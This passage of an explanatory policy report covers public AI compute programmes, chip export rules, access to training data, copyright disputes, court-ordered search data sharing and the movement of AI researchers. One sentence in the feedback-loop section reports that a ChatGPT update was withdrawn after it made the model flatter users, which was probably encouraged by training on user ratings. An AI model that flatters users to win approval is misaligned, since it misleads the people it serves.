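The planned "gigafactories" are meant for training very large models. Each would have around 100,000 advanced chips, several times as many as JUPITER. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025 and had received 76 expressions of interest by June. These were not binding, so they are a better measure of interest in subsidies than of future capacity. Private partners would provide much of the money and would presumably expect paying customers, so a gigafactory might benefit European companies more than university groups.

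India's government subsidises the use of chips in private data centres instead of building a national machine. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which it approved in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,370 crore (roughly $1.25 billion), data centres bid to supply chips, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the hourly rate for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 it reported more than 38,000 chips on offer, at an average subsidised price of about ₹65 (less than one US dollar) an hour. The 38,000 chips are of several makes and ages, so the total in H100-equivalents is different. The figure also covers all the chips suppliers have offered, which may be more than users have booked.

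In 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national language model and gave it 4,096 H100s from this supply for six months. If they ran without a break, they would provide about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly 13 times the largest grant in the British call. A programme with a fixed supply has to choose between one such project and hundreds of small ones, and the choice depends on whether the aim is a national model or more people doing research.

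### One comparison of scale

NAIRR is the easiest programme to compare with a frontier developer, because *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the chips in NAIRR's federally funded machines as of January 2026. Five machines have a total of 1,360 H100s or chips with equivalent processors (608, 456, 136, 80 and 80).

By Epoch AI's conversion, an A100, the previous generation of chip, equals just under a third of an H100. The 872 A100s on the list therefore add about 275 H100-equivalents, and the other older Nvidia chips add about 120. This brings NAIRR's total to about 1,750, excluding a few experimental machines.

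OpenAI was using about 1.7 million chips at the end of 2025, nearly a thousand times as many as NAIRR. If every NAIRR chip ran all year for AI research, OpenAI's chips could match that computing in about nine hours.

Other sciences share the NAIRR machines, so AI projects get less than the full 1,750, but the list also leaves out donated cloud time. One of the larger donations, a million H100-hours announced in Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), equals 114 chips running for a year. OpenAI uses many of its chips to answer customers' questions, but even if it kept only a tenth for research, it would have about a hundred times NAIRR's capacity.

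If NAIRR's 1,750 chips were shared equally among the roughly 360 teams and educators it supports a year, each would have about five for the whole year, more than doubling what many academics have. But the 9 million GPU-hours allocated to Apertus 1.5 alone would use about three-quarters of a year on all of NAIRR's H100-class chips.

### Chips across borders

All these programmes serve people in the country or region that pays for them. A government elsewhere can buy chips if it has the money and the seller's government allows it. Epoch AI estimates that sovereign AI projects made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies appear to own most of the machines in these projects, so government support does not guarantee that the public can use them. A government that wants computing time for its universities has to write that into the deal.

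The United States decides who can buy most leading chips. It has restricted sales to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a worldwide rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule let 18 allies buy freely and continued to bar countries under American arms embargoes, including China. It capped most other countries at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap, and companies that met American security standards could get more.

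India and Switzerland, the home of Apertus, were both in the capped group. The exemption for small orders would often have been enough for a Swiss university, but India's public programme alone could have used up much of the country's allowance. The rule's defenders argued that without caps, chips would reach China through third countries and the largest training clusters might move abroad. Opponents, including Nvidia, replied that the caps would push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. Both effects are plausible, but the rule did not last long enough for anyone to tell which was larger.

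In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. It turned instead to agreements with individual countries and companies. That November, the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed Gulf companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met security and reporting requirements. In January 2026, the department also eased its policy on China by agreeing to consider, case by case, licences for the H200, a chip somewhat better than the H100. Sellers had to show that American buyers would still have enough chips.

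Poor countries were unlikely to reach the caps, so they gained much less than rich buyers when the caps ended. Individual deals also favour governments with something to offer, such as investment, energy or political support. A university consortium in a country with none of these has little to bargain with.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. That is slightly more than the American task force had wanted for the United States alone. The summit's declaration does not oblige any signatory to supply chips or pay into a fund. The UN General Assembly had created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, with its first full meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue is a forum for discussion and can't collect contributions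 or allocate computing time, so the fund would still need donors even if countries reached agreement there.

### Compute in return for safety commitments

Some proposals would offer countries computing power if they accept rules on its use. The usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. Under a similar agreement for AI, a country might get chips or cloud time if it agreed to report large training runs, admit inspectors and require safety tests.

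The American conditions on chip exports are a partial precedent, because they show that a supplier can attach obligations to access and that buyers will accept them. But these obligations mostly concern theft, resale and Chinese involvement, so a company can keep its chips secure and still train a dangerous model on them.

Whether the supplier can take the computing power back matters a great deal. It can cut off cloud time within minutes if the recipient breaks the agreement. Chips in the recipient's own data centre are much harder to recover, although the supplier can withhold repairs, software updates and newer chips. Recipients, unlike suppliers, prefer chips that the recipient owns, because a country that wants to depend less on foreign suppliers gains little from a service that one of them can switch off. A workable bargain would probably have to combine some chips that the country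 owns with a larger supply that it rents under conditions.

Another problem is that the offer appeals most to countries with little computing power, which are the least likely to train a dangerous frontier model soon. The countries and companies whose restraint matters most already have their own chips or can pay for them. Defenders can answer that it is easier to agree on rules before a country has a large industry to protect, and that wide membership makes it harder for a developer to move somewhere without rules. That seems right, but it means the bargain would mainly help prevent future problems and would do little to slow today's leading developers.

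### Criticisms and replies

Dependence on donors is the easiest criticism to document. Companies' pledges to the NAIRR pilot included $20 million of Microsoft cloud credits and $24 million of computing on Nvidia's cloud, according to NSF. By September 2025 the programme listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "On Pause", and it still did in January 2026. A doctoral project takes years, so a student can't plan one around donated computing that might stop. Researchers who study a company's products may also hesitate to criticise it if they need its credits.

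NAIRR addresses part of this by letting applicants who ask only for government-funded machines keep their proposals hidden from the companies. Donations also provide things that no public machine offers, such as access to the newest closed models. The reasonable conclusion is that donated credits are a useful supplement for short projects, but that a programme needs enough publicly funded computing power to keep running without them.

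Critics also argue that buying more chips is a poor use of money if public machines stand idle. Zachariadis and colleagues found that jobs used only about a quarter of the capacity of Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University, in the months of records they replayed. However, those records end in May 2023, before NAIRR began, and Anvil has since added H100s. Low average use at one cluster in that period is therefore weak evidence about the demand for scarce AI chips now.

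According to the same study, services usually count the hours a user reserves, even if the reserved chip is idle. DiRAC cancels unused time at the end of each quarter and reviews large projects that use less than 80 per cent of their allocation. This frees time for others, but it may also tempt people to run pointless jobs to protect their allocation. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend that services measure useful work as well as reserved time. They also found in simulations that better rules for ordering the queue, which cost almost nothing to adopt, cut the average wait to 83 minutes, from 113 when jobs were served in order of arrival.

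Critics are right that public capacity is too small for frontier work, and planned expansion may not change that. Britain hopes to have twenty times Isambard-AI's present capacity by 2030. That would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents, or 6 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years. Supporters reply that these programmes exist for research that companies neglect, and the security work in Louisiana supports this. The reply fails only when governments promise more, such as independence from foreign developers.

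Finally, much of the public money ends up with the companies that dominate the market. Britain and the EU buy mostly Nvidia chips, and India pays data centres that have bought them. Nvidia's gifts to NAIRR may bring it future customers, since students learn to use its software through them. A programme that wants leading chips has few alternatives, though governments can support some by buying them. Dawn, the first AIRR machine at Cambridge, has Intel chips, and NAIRR offers time on several experimental designs. In July 2026, DSIT was looking for a site for a supercomputer that would combine different types of chip.

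Most AI software is designed for Nvidia's chips, so a small team using a less common chip may face more problems like those the Apertus engineers fixed, and have nobody to solve them. Public buyers who want to weaken Nvidia's position would therefore have to pay for engineers as well as machines.

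## Access to training data

A team that wins time on a public supercomputer still needs training data. Any number of developers can train on the same text at the same time, whereas only one can use a given chip. Data is therefore scarce only where its holders withhold it or charge a lot for it, or where nobody has collected it yet.

### Who holds each kind of data

Most pre-training data comes from the public web, and much of it is easy to get. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. In 2024 Hugging Face filtered them into FineWeb, a free dataset of about 15 trillion tokens. Stanford HAI reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their largest models. A newcomer therefore can't tell how far the free datasets fall short of the ones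 these companies use.

Publishers and online platforms sell access to their archives of news, books, photographs and forum posts. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year. Each deal costs several times as much per year as NAIRR's operations centre.

Records of what people type, click and correct stay with the company that runs the service. Most of these records are private, and terms of service often forbid rivals from collecting the public ones. The European Commission is investigating Google for training its models on YouTube data while preventing other developers from doing the same, according to *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), the law firm Macfarlanes' account of Google's disputes with the EU.

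For post-training, developers also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write questions and model answers, usually under contracts that keep the results confidential. Mercor, a company that recruits such experts, said in late 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. At that rate, 10,000 examples that took two hours each would cost $1.7 million, a small expense for a frontier developer but one that few university groups could afford.

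Many languages have little training data. English accounts for over 40 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, while Hindi accounts for about 0.2 per cent, although it has more than half a billion speakers. Some languages are mainly spoken, so someone has to record and transcribe them first. Broadcasters, churches and government offices have useful material, but it is often on tape or paper.

Developers can also use one model to generate training data for another. Stanford HAI finds that mixing this synthetic data with real data can speed up training five- to tenfold, but the final model is no better than one trained on real data. Training on synthetic data alone has worked for small models and narrow tasks, including some in languages with little text. Synthetic data can therefore supplement a small collection of real data, but it can't yet replace a large one. This limit matters because,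 in one Epoch AI projection, developers could use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, which would make private data more valuable.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

A company with many users may be able to gain a lasting advantage through a data feedback loop, which *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes. Users' prompts, corrections and preferences show the company where its model fails, especially on unusual requests that its own testers did not foresee. The company fine-tunes the model on these records, and the better model attracts more users, who generate more records. Economists who model AI races treat the loop as one source of first-mover advantage.

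The loop breaks if any step fails. For example, users may not reveal whether an answer was right, or the improvement may be too small for them to notice. Choi and colleagues base their account of the loop on reports by competition authorities and do not measure its strength.

The best evidence comes from web search. In the US government's case against Google, the judge found that exclusive contracts had let Google see far more queries than its rivals. The queries improved its results, and better results brought in more users and advertising money. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Closing Argument* (2025) quotes the finding that rivals without this scale "remained at a persistent competitive disadvantage".

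Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues tested part of the loop in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2022). They kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied how much user data it had. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, and the remaining gap came from less popular search terms. But better results don't guarantee more users. A field experiment with American internet users in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) found that many people stay with the default search engine because they pay little attention to the choice. The economists concluded that giving Google's query and click data to Microsoft might change market shares only a little.

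There is less evidence for AI models. The company behind Cursor, a coding assistant, reported in September 2025 that it had trained its code-suggestion model on whether users accepted suggestions. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Acceptance is an unusually clear signal, whereas in a conversation people may reward an answer because it pleases them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it flatter users, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

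ChatGPT has also had far more users than Anthropic's Claude for years, yet Anthropic's models have matched or beaten OpenAI's on many tests. This should not have happened if the loop were strong enough to lock in a leader. The loop seems to matter most for rare requests and for products where users show clearly what worked, and much less for a model's general ability.

### Crawler blocking and exclusive access

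Website owners can tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. For *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined these files and the terms of service of about 14,000 web domains. The domains were sources for C4 and other widely used training datasets. Within a year, from 2023 to 2024, owners used robots.txt to restrict about 5 per cent of the text in C4. Among its most important and actively maintained sources, the share was over 28 per cent. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4, and they often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

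The difference between 5 and 28 per cent is probably because much of the web is old pages that nobody maintains. The owners of valuable sites noticed the crawlers and responded.

Blocking has since become easier. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It also started a trial in which site owners could charge crawlers for each page. Around the start of 2026, the marketing company BuzzStream found that 79 per cent of the leading British and American news sites it checked had instructions blocking at least one crawler that gathers training data. Crawlers can ignore such instructions, so they mostly restrict developers that choose to obey them.

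Newcomers also lose more than established developers, who keep the copies they made before the blocks. Apertus's developers gave up this advantage by honouring opt-outs retroactively. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025), from the same Swiss universities, compared small models trained with and without the pages whose owners had opted out as of January 2025. Leaving out these pages hardly reduced general knowledge, but models trained without major publishers' content did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

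Some access is exclusive in practice. In mid-2024, after its deal with Google, Reddit blocked other major search engines from its recent posts. Many licences are not exclusive, and the Associated Press has agreements with both OpenAI and Google. But a price that only the largest developers can pay excludes start-ups as effectively as an exclusive licence would. Google has a further advantage because a site that blocks its search crawler drops out of Google's results, and few site owners can do without the traffic those results bring.

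### What copyright disputes cost

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training and so did not need permission. One judge added that such copying would often be illegal if it harmed the market for the originals. Anthropic still faced claims over pirated copies in its library and settled them for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. That September a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool.

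ROSS had closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. A large developer can survive a billion-dollar settlement, but a small one may run out of money before a court decides whether it broke the law. Legal uncertainty is therefore worse for small developers than a clear rule would be. A duty to license all training data would also favour large developers, who can spread the fees over more customers.

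### Open collections

Developers can avoid these disputes by training only on text that anyone may copy. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, court decisions and parliamentary debates. They accepted works in the public domain or under licences that allow any use, including commercial use. They left out text generated by AI models, because it is unclear who may license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

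Finding out what a licence covers took much of the effort. People often repost someone else's work under a licence they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". A web page may also carry an open licence that applies to only one picture on it. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for licence markers, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. For speech, the team chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own openly licensed material, and transcribed over 470,000 hours of video.

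To test the collection, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing power but on unlicensed text. The 1-trillion-token model did better than comparable models on tests of knowledge and coding but worse on some tests of everyday common sense, possibly because open collections contain few personal blogs or pages about hobbies.

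The comparison was fair, but Meta released those models in 2023. The comparison shows that a small developer can respect copyright without falling behind others with the same budget, but a frontier developer would need many times more text than the Common Pile contains.

*Common Corpus* (2025) describes a similarly sized collection of about 2 trillion tokens, with a licence entry for each document. Kandpal and colleagues object that these entries are incomplete for some sources, and that one source is known for wrong licence information. They also report that models trained on the Common Pile did better than those trained on Common Corpus. However, Common Corpus covers more languages and has much less English text, which puts models trained on it at a disadvantage on English tests.

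Libraries can add books that never reached the web. In June 2025 Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative, which Microsoft and OpenAI help to fund, released *Institutional Books 1.0*. It contains 983,004 public-domain volumes in 254 languages, or about 242 billion tokens. Google had scanned the books years earlier, and Harvard mainly cleaned up the text, checked the rights and made the collection available to others. The collection is only about an eighth the size of Common Corpus, and many of the books are from the nineteenth century. They are useful for training models on history and on languages with little text online, but not on modern medicine.

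### Languages with little text

People in Africa and India are creating the missing data themselves. African Next Voices recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, or about $240 per hour of speech. In India, the research group AI4Bharat recorded 7,348 hours from 16,237 speakers in 22 languages for *IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024). AI4Bharat had transcribed only 1,639 of those hours at first publication, but still used the data to build a speech recogniser for all 22 languages.

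At normal speaking speed, 9,000 hours is roughly 80 million words, far too few to pre-train a capable language model. Small collections can still be very useful if developers use them to fine-tune a model already trained on other languages. *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (Adelani, Alabi and colleagues, 2022), by a team from Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, showed this for 16 African languages. Fine-tuning a large existing model on a few thousand carefully translated sentences worked better than the other methods tested. A modest grant can therefore pay for real progress in translation and speech recognition, but only if someone else has already published a large multilingual model.

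### The American order against Google

Courts and regulators can also force a company to share data. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in search by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine. *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) explains the final judgment, which orders Google to share data from its index of the web and records of how users search. The order aims to remove an advantage in scale that Google gained illegally.

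Companies that offer chatbots can qualify if one of the chatbot's main functions is answering questions on a wide range of topics. They must meet security standards, show a plan to compete, and requalify every year. They may use the data to improve their algorithms and products, but only to serve users through a search engine, search advertising or an AI product. They can't sell the data or pass it on without permission.

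The remedy is narrower than the government wanted. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* describes the data as a one-time snapshot, which will become outdated as people search for new things. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the judge weakened the data-sharing proposals so much that they may not work. It estimates that Google's index is at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, is more hopeful, provided the data is fresh and its price reflects its cost. Competitors can also license Google's search results for up to five years, but for no more than 40 per cent of their queries in the first year.

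The judgment took effect in February 2026, but by late May Google had shared nothing, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). A technical committee still had to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the test for who qualifies. Mehta refused to pause the order during Google's appeal because any sharing was months away. The government must give 45 days' notice before sharing starts, and Google can then ask again for a pause.

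Google argues in its appeal that AI companies should get nothing, since their products did not exist in the period the case covered and they are succeeding without help. Mehta had already rejected a similar argument, reasoning that Google could otherwise carry its dominance in search over to AI. In November the technical committee told Mehta that AI companies could receive Google's search results without using them for "grounding", which means basing a chatbot's answers on retrieved pages (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). The appeal court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

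### The European order

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data whether or not it has broken competition law. Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, but almost nobody wanted it. The dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, adds that the data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived. Google charged €3 per 1,000 distinct queries in each country, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches*, so 100 million distinct queries from one country would have cost €300,000.

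The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* reports that Google's method removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique queries. Klein and colleagues found that small search engines fall behind on rare searches, so Google was leaving out the data its competitors most needed.

In July 2026 the Commission specified what Google must provide. Recipients can get data continuously for up to five years, with a delay of at least seven days. They pay what the sharing costs Google plus a limited return on capital, though Google may charge very large rivals more. Chatbots with search functions can qualify, but every recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of service there or, if it is newer, more than €50 million in investment.

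This helps established search companies and well-funded AI developers, but a university group would have to run a search service to meet the conditions. Recipients also may not train general-purpose AI models on the data. For example, OpenAI could use it to help ChatGPT find better web pages, but not to train its next model. So far, compelled sharing has opened up search much more than training data.

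Google must start sharing data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). It has promised data samples from 16 November 2026. But in September it challenged the decision in court and asked for the data-sharing order to be suspended in the meantime, as CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order* reported. The court had not ruled by early November. Macfarlanes notes that the court took about three months over similar requests, so it could rule on this one just before sharing is due to begin.

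### Privacy, consent and unpaid work

Search records can reveal illnesses, debts and crimes. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of their names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Google objects that the European order makes it hand over personal data and then trust the recipients to keep people unidentifiable.

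The Commission's method addresses what went wrong at AOL, which kept each person's searches together. Google must separate each user's searches, remove account names and exact times, and delete queries that are very long or contain rare terms such as street addresses. Each user in the data must also share a location, device type and language with at least 999 others. Contracts forbid attempts to identify people, and outside auditors check every recipient before it gets the full data and at least once a year afterwards.

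Some risk remains, since nobody can recall leaked data. Deleting more data would lower the risk but also remove more of the rare searches that make the data useful. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission hits the nail on the head* describes the same conflict in the law, which demands both anonymity and useful data. The Commission's compromise seems reasonable for separate search queries. Chatbot conversations are longer and more personal, so the same method would protect people less if a regulator ordered developers to share them.

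Writers and artists raise a different objection, that developers use their work without asking. Developers reply that training resembles reading, and that asking millions of people is impossible. The Common Pile weakens the argument that asking is impossible, at least for small models. But an open licence is imperfect consent, as Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge, because many people chose theirs before anyone trained language models on such text. Most of these licences also require users to credit the author, which is difficult because researchers can't yet reliably trace a model's answer to the texts that influenced it.

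Automated scraping also raises costs for Wikipedia, which volunteers write. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in April 2025 that traffic from image and video downloads had grown by half since January 2024, mainly because of scraping. It now sells companies a faster data service, which recovers some of the cost while Wikipedia stays free.

Speakers of small languages have more to lose, because a company could turn their recordings into a product and sell it back to them. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media gathered over 300 hours of labelled speech from volunteers in ten days, built its own speech recogniser and refused to make the recordings public. African lawyers and researchers have written the Nwulite Obodo licence to give users in developing countries free access and ask others to share the benefits.

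Such terms keep the data out of the Common Pile, which accepts only licences that let anyone use a work for any purpose. They also make it harder for a well-meaning developer elsewhere to support the language. But people who expect a fair return are more likely to record another thousand hours, and for most of these languages nobody else will make the recordings.

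## Where skilled people work and how they could be spread more widely

Speech recordings are of little use without people who can train a model on them, and these people can usually choose where to work. Over the past two decades, many have moved from universities to companies, and many from poorer countries to richer ones.

### From universities to companies

About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2020, and 77 per cent did in 2022. In 2024, Stanford HAI counts 288 who joined companies, 145 who took university jobs and nine who went into government, so industry's share fell to 65 per cent. Company hiring was about the same as in 2022, when it was 280, but university hiring almost doubled from 79.

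Stanford HAI treats these numbers as evidence against a brain drain, but this may be premature. The Computing Research Association, whose survey supplies the data, has newer figures covering computing PhDs in all specialties. Industry's share fell from 63 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2024, then rose to 61 per cent in 2025. Some graduates may have stayed at universities only because technology companies were hiring less. The academic jobs also include temporary research posts, which people can later leave for a company.

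*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census records of jobs and pay, and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Industry employed 48 per cent of them in 2001 and 68 per cent by 2019, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute. Universities have also expanded, and *Position* (2025), a critique of AI conferences, estimates that the number of AI faculty has nearly doubled in a decade. But companies want many of the same people. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used data on 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicts a move to a top technology company more strongly than a move to a university.

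### Pay, compute and colleagues

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts annual pay at roughly $50,000 for a postdoc (a researcher on a temporary contract after the PhD), $1 million for most researchers at frontier developers and over $30 million for a few stars. Akcigit and colleagues find that the top 1 per cent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the difference in 2001. Sternlicht's *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (2025) reported that even people who have just finished a PhD can get seven-figure offers.

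The bidding became public in the summer of 2025, when Meta set up a new group to catch up with its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta also reportedly offered one researcher, the co-founder of a small start-up, $250 million over four years, according to *Why sky-high pay for AI researchers is bad* (2026).

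Such offers make more sense when compared with compute budgets. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $380 billion on AI in 2025. If one researcher's ideas make a $10 billion cluster 1 per cent more productive, they are worth $100 million to its owner. The same ideas are worth far less to a university with a few hundred chips. This is one reason talent gathers where compute already is, and why the companies with the most chips can rationally outbid everyone else.

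Klyman and colleagues argue that the best researchers tend to join employers with enough compute, because the amount of compute determines which experiments they can run. Researchers also want strong colleagues, and some care about an employer's safety record. At least two researchers who joined Meta's new group went back to OpenAI within weeks. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that former OpenAI staff founded in 2025, lost one co-founder to Meta that October and two more to OpenAI in January 2026, even though it had raised $2 billion.

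### What the departures cost

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on teaching. It identifies 221 AI professors at American and Canadian universities who took jobs in industry between 2004 and 2018, 68 of whom kept a part-time university post. Students from universities that lost more professors went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. In an early draft of the paper, a one-standard-deviation rise in departures of tenured professors, four to six years before a class graduated, was associated with about 13 per cent fewer AI founders in that class.

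Gofman and Jin tested whether shocks to the university or its city could explain the pattern, and found them an unlikely cause. A university in decline, for example, might lose both its professors and its ambitious students, which would produce the same pattern even if teaching had no effect. The timing also supports lost teaching as the cause. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, an account of the early draft, reports that the effect was strongest for students who enrolled after the professor had left and therefore missed the teaching altogether. It also reports that the effect was largest for PhD students. Start-ups are only one measure of what a university produces, and the study does not set the loss against what the professors achieved in their new jobs.

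Companies also influence what the field studies. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. They worried that public-interest research with no commercial use would be neglected. Their data can't show which projects academics would otherwise have chosen.

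*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with industry authors at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had clearly fallen by 2024. Yet *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that researchers at top AI venues cite industry-funded papers more than before. Companies have kept hiring, so the most likely explanation for the decline is that they publish less of what their staff learn.

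Akcigit and colleagues find that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) describes work by Jurowetzki and colleagues on 143,000 AI researchers, whose papers became less novel and less cited the longer they spent in industry. These findings don't show that people do worse research in companies, because their best results may never be published, but the public loses access to any results that are withheld.

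### Between countries

The United States has by far the most AI researchers among the countries Stanford HAI compares, which exclude China, but it no longer gains many from abroad. The counts come from the company Zeki and cover people who publish AI research, file patents or release models. In 2025 the United States had about 220,500, India 50,500 and Germany 48,500. The net flow into the United States fell from about 325 people a month in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025. India lost about 17 a month and Canada seven.

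The net flow of researchers to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017. Stanford HAI presents this as a drop in the number moving there, but a net flow can also shrink because more people leave, and the data does not separate the two. Even at its 2022 peak, the net flow added less than 2 per cent a year to the number of researchers in the United States. The decline will therefore take years to change where most researchers are, unless it turns into a large outflow.

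The causes of the decline are uncertain. Zeki blames cuts to American science funding, less hiring by large companies and the rise of sovereign AI elsewhere, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025). BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's Web Geniuses Go?* finds that the decline began before the recent changes in American policy, and attributes it to a general slowdown in hiring and migration. Foreigners still hold nearly 40 per cent of AI jobs at top American technology companies, and earn on average twice what competitors offer in countries such as Canada and France.

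The number of AI researchers and engineers grew by 65 per cent in Germany and 87 per cent in the Netherlands in 2025, according to figures from the think tank Interface reported in Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* (2026). But in Zeki's data, Germany lost slightly more people than it gained. Migration could hardly produce growth of 65 per cent in a year, so much of Interface's increase probably comes from residents who took up AI work or changed their job titles.

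Surveys of scientists' intentions suggest a bigger exodus from the United States than has happened. In one survey described by AAU, an association of research universities, the share of young American scientists who expected to stay in the country fell from 93 to 72 per cent in six months, though they gave the earlier answer from memory. Yet about 93 per cent of the computing PhDs who graduated in the United States in 2025 took their first job there, among those whose location the Computing Research Association knows. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

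The supply of students may matter more in the long run. In an older CSET survey of 254 AI PhD graduates from top American universities, 82 per cent had chosen the United States for the quality of its education and 48 per cent for future jobs. International applications to American computing doctorates rose by 88 per cent between 2022 and 2025, but new doctoral enrolments in computer science fell by 15 per cent in 2025.

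### The H-1B fee

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreigners for a few years. In September 2025 President Trump raised the fee for new applicants abroad to $100,000. It had been between $2,000 and $5,000. The Korea Times' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) notes that the order exempted renewals and people already in the country on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers.

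The $100,000 fee is about a tenth of a typical researcher's annual pay at a frontier developer, but twice a postdoc's salary at a university. It therefore favours the employers that already attract the most talent. A December 2025 rule also favours them by replacing the random visa lottery with one that gives better odds to higher-paid applicants.

The White House reported that applications from abroad fell by nearly 97 per cent and registrations by the largest IT outsourcing companies by 92 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). Outsourcing companies rarely train models, so these numbers are weak evidence about AI researchers.

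In June 2026 a federal judge sided with 20 states and voided the $100,000 H-1B visa fee (CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026)), and in July an appeals court left it blocked. A judge in another case had upheld the fee, and that ruling is also on appeal (Littler's *Appellate Court Pauses $100,000 H-1B Fee Policy* (2026)). Trump still extended the order imposing the fee for another year in September. The government will probably argue that the earlier ruling does not cover the new order, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026).

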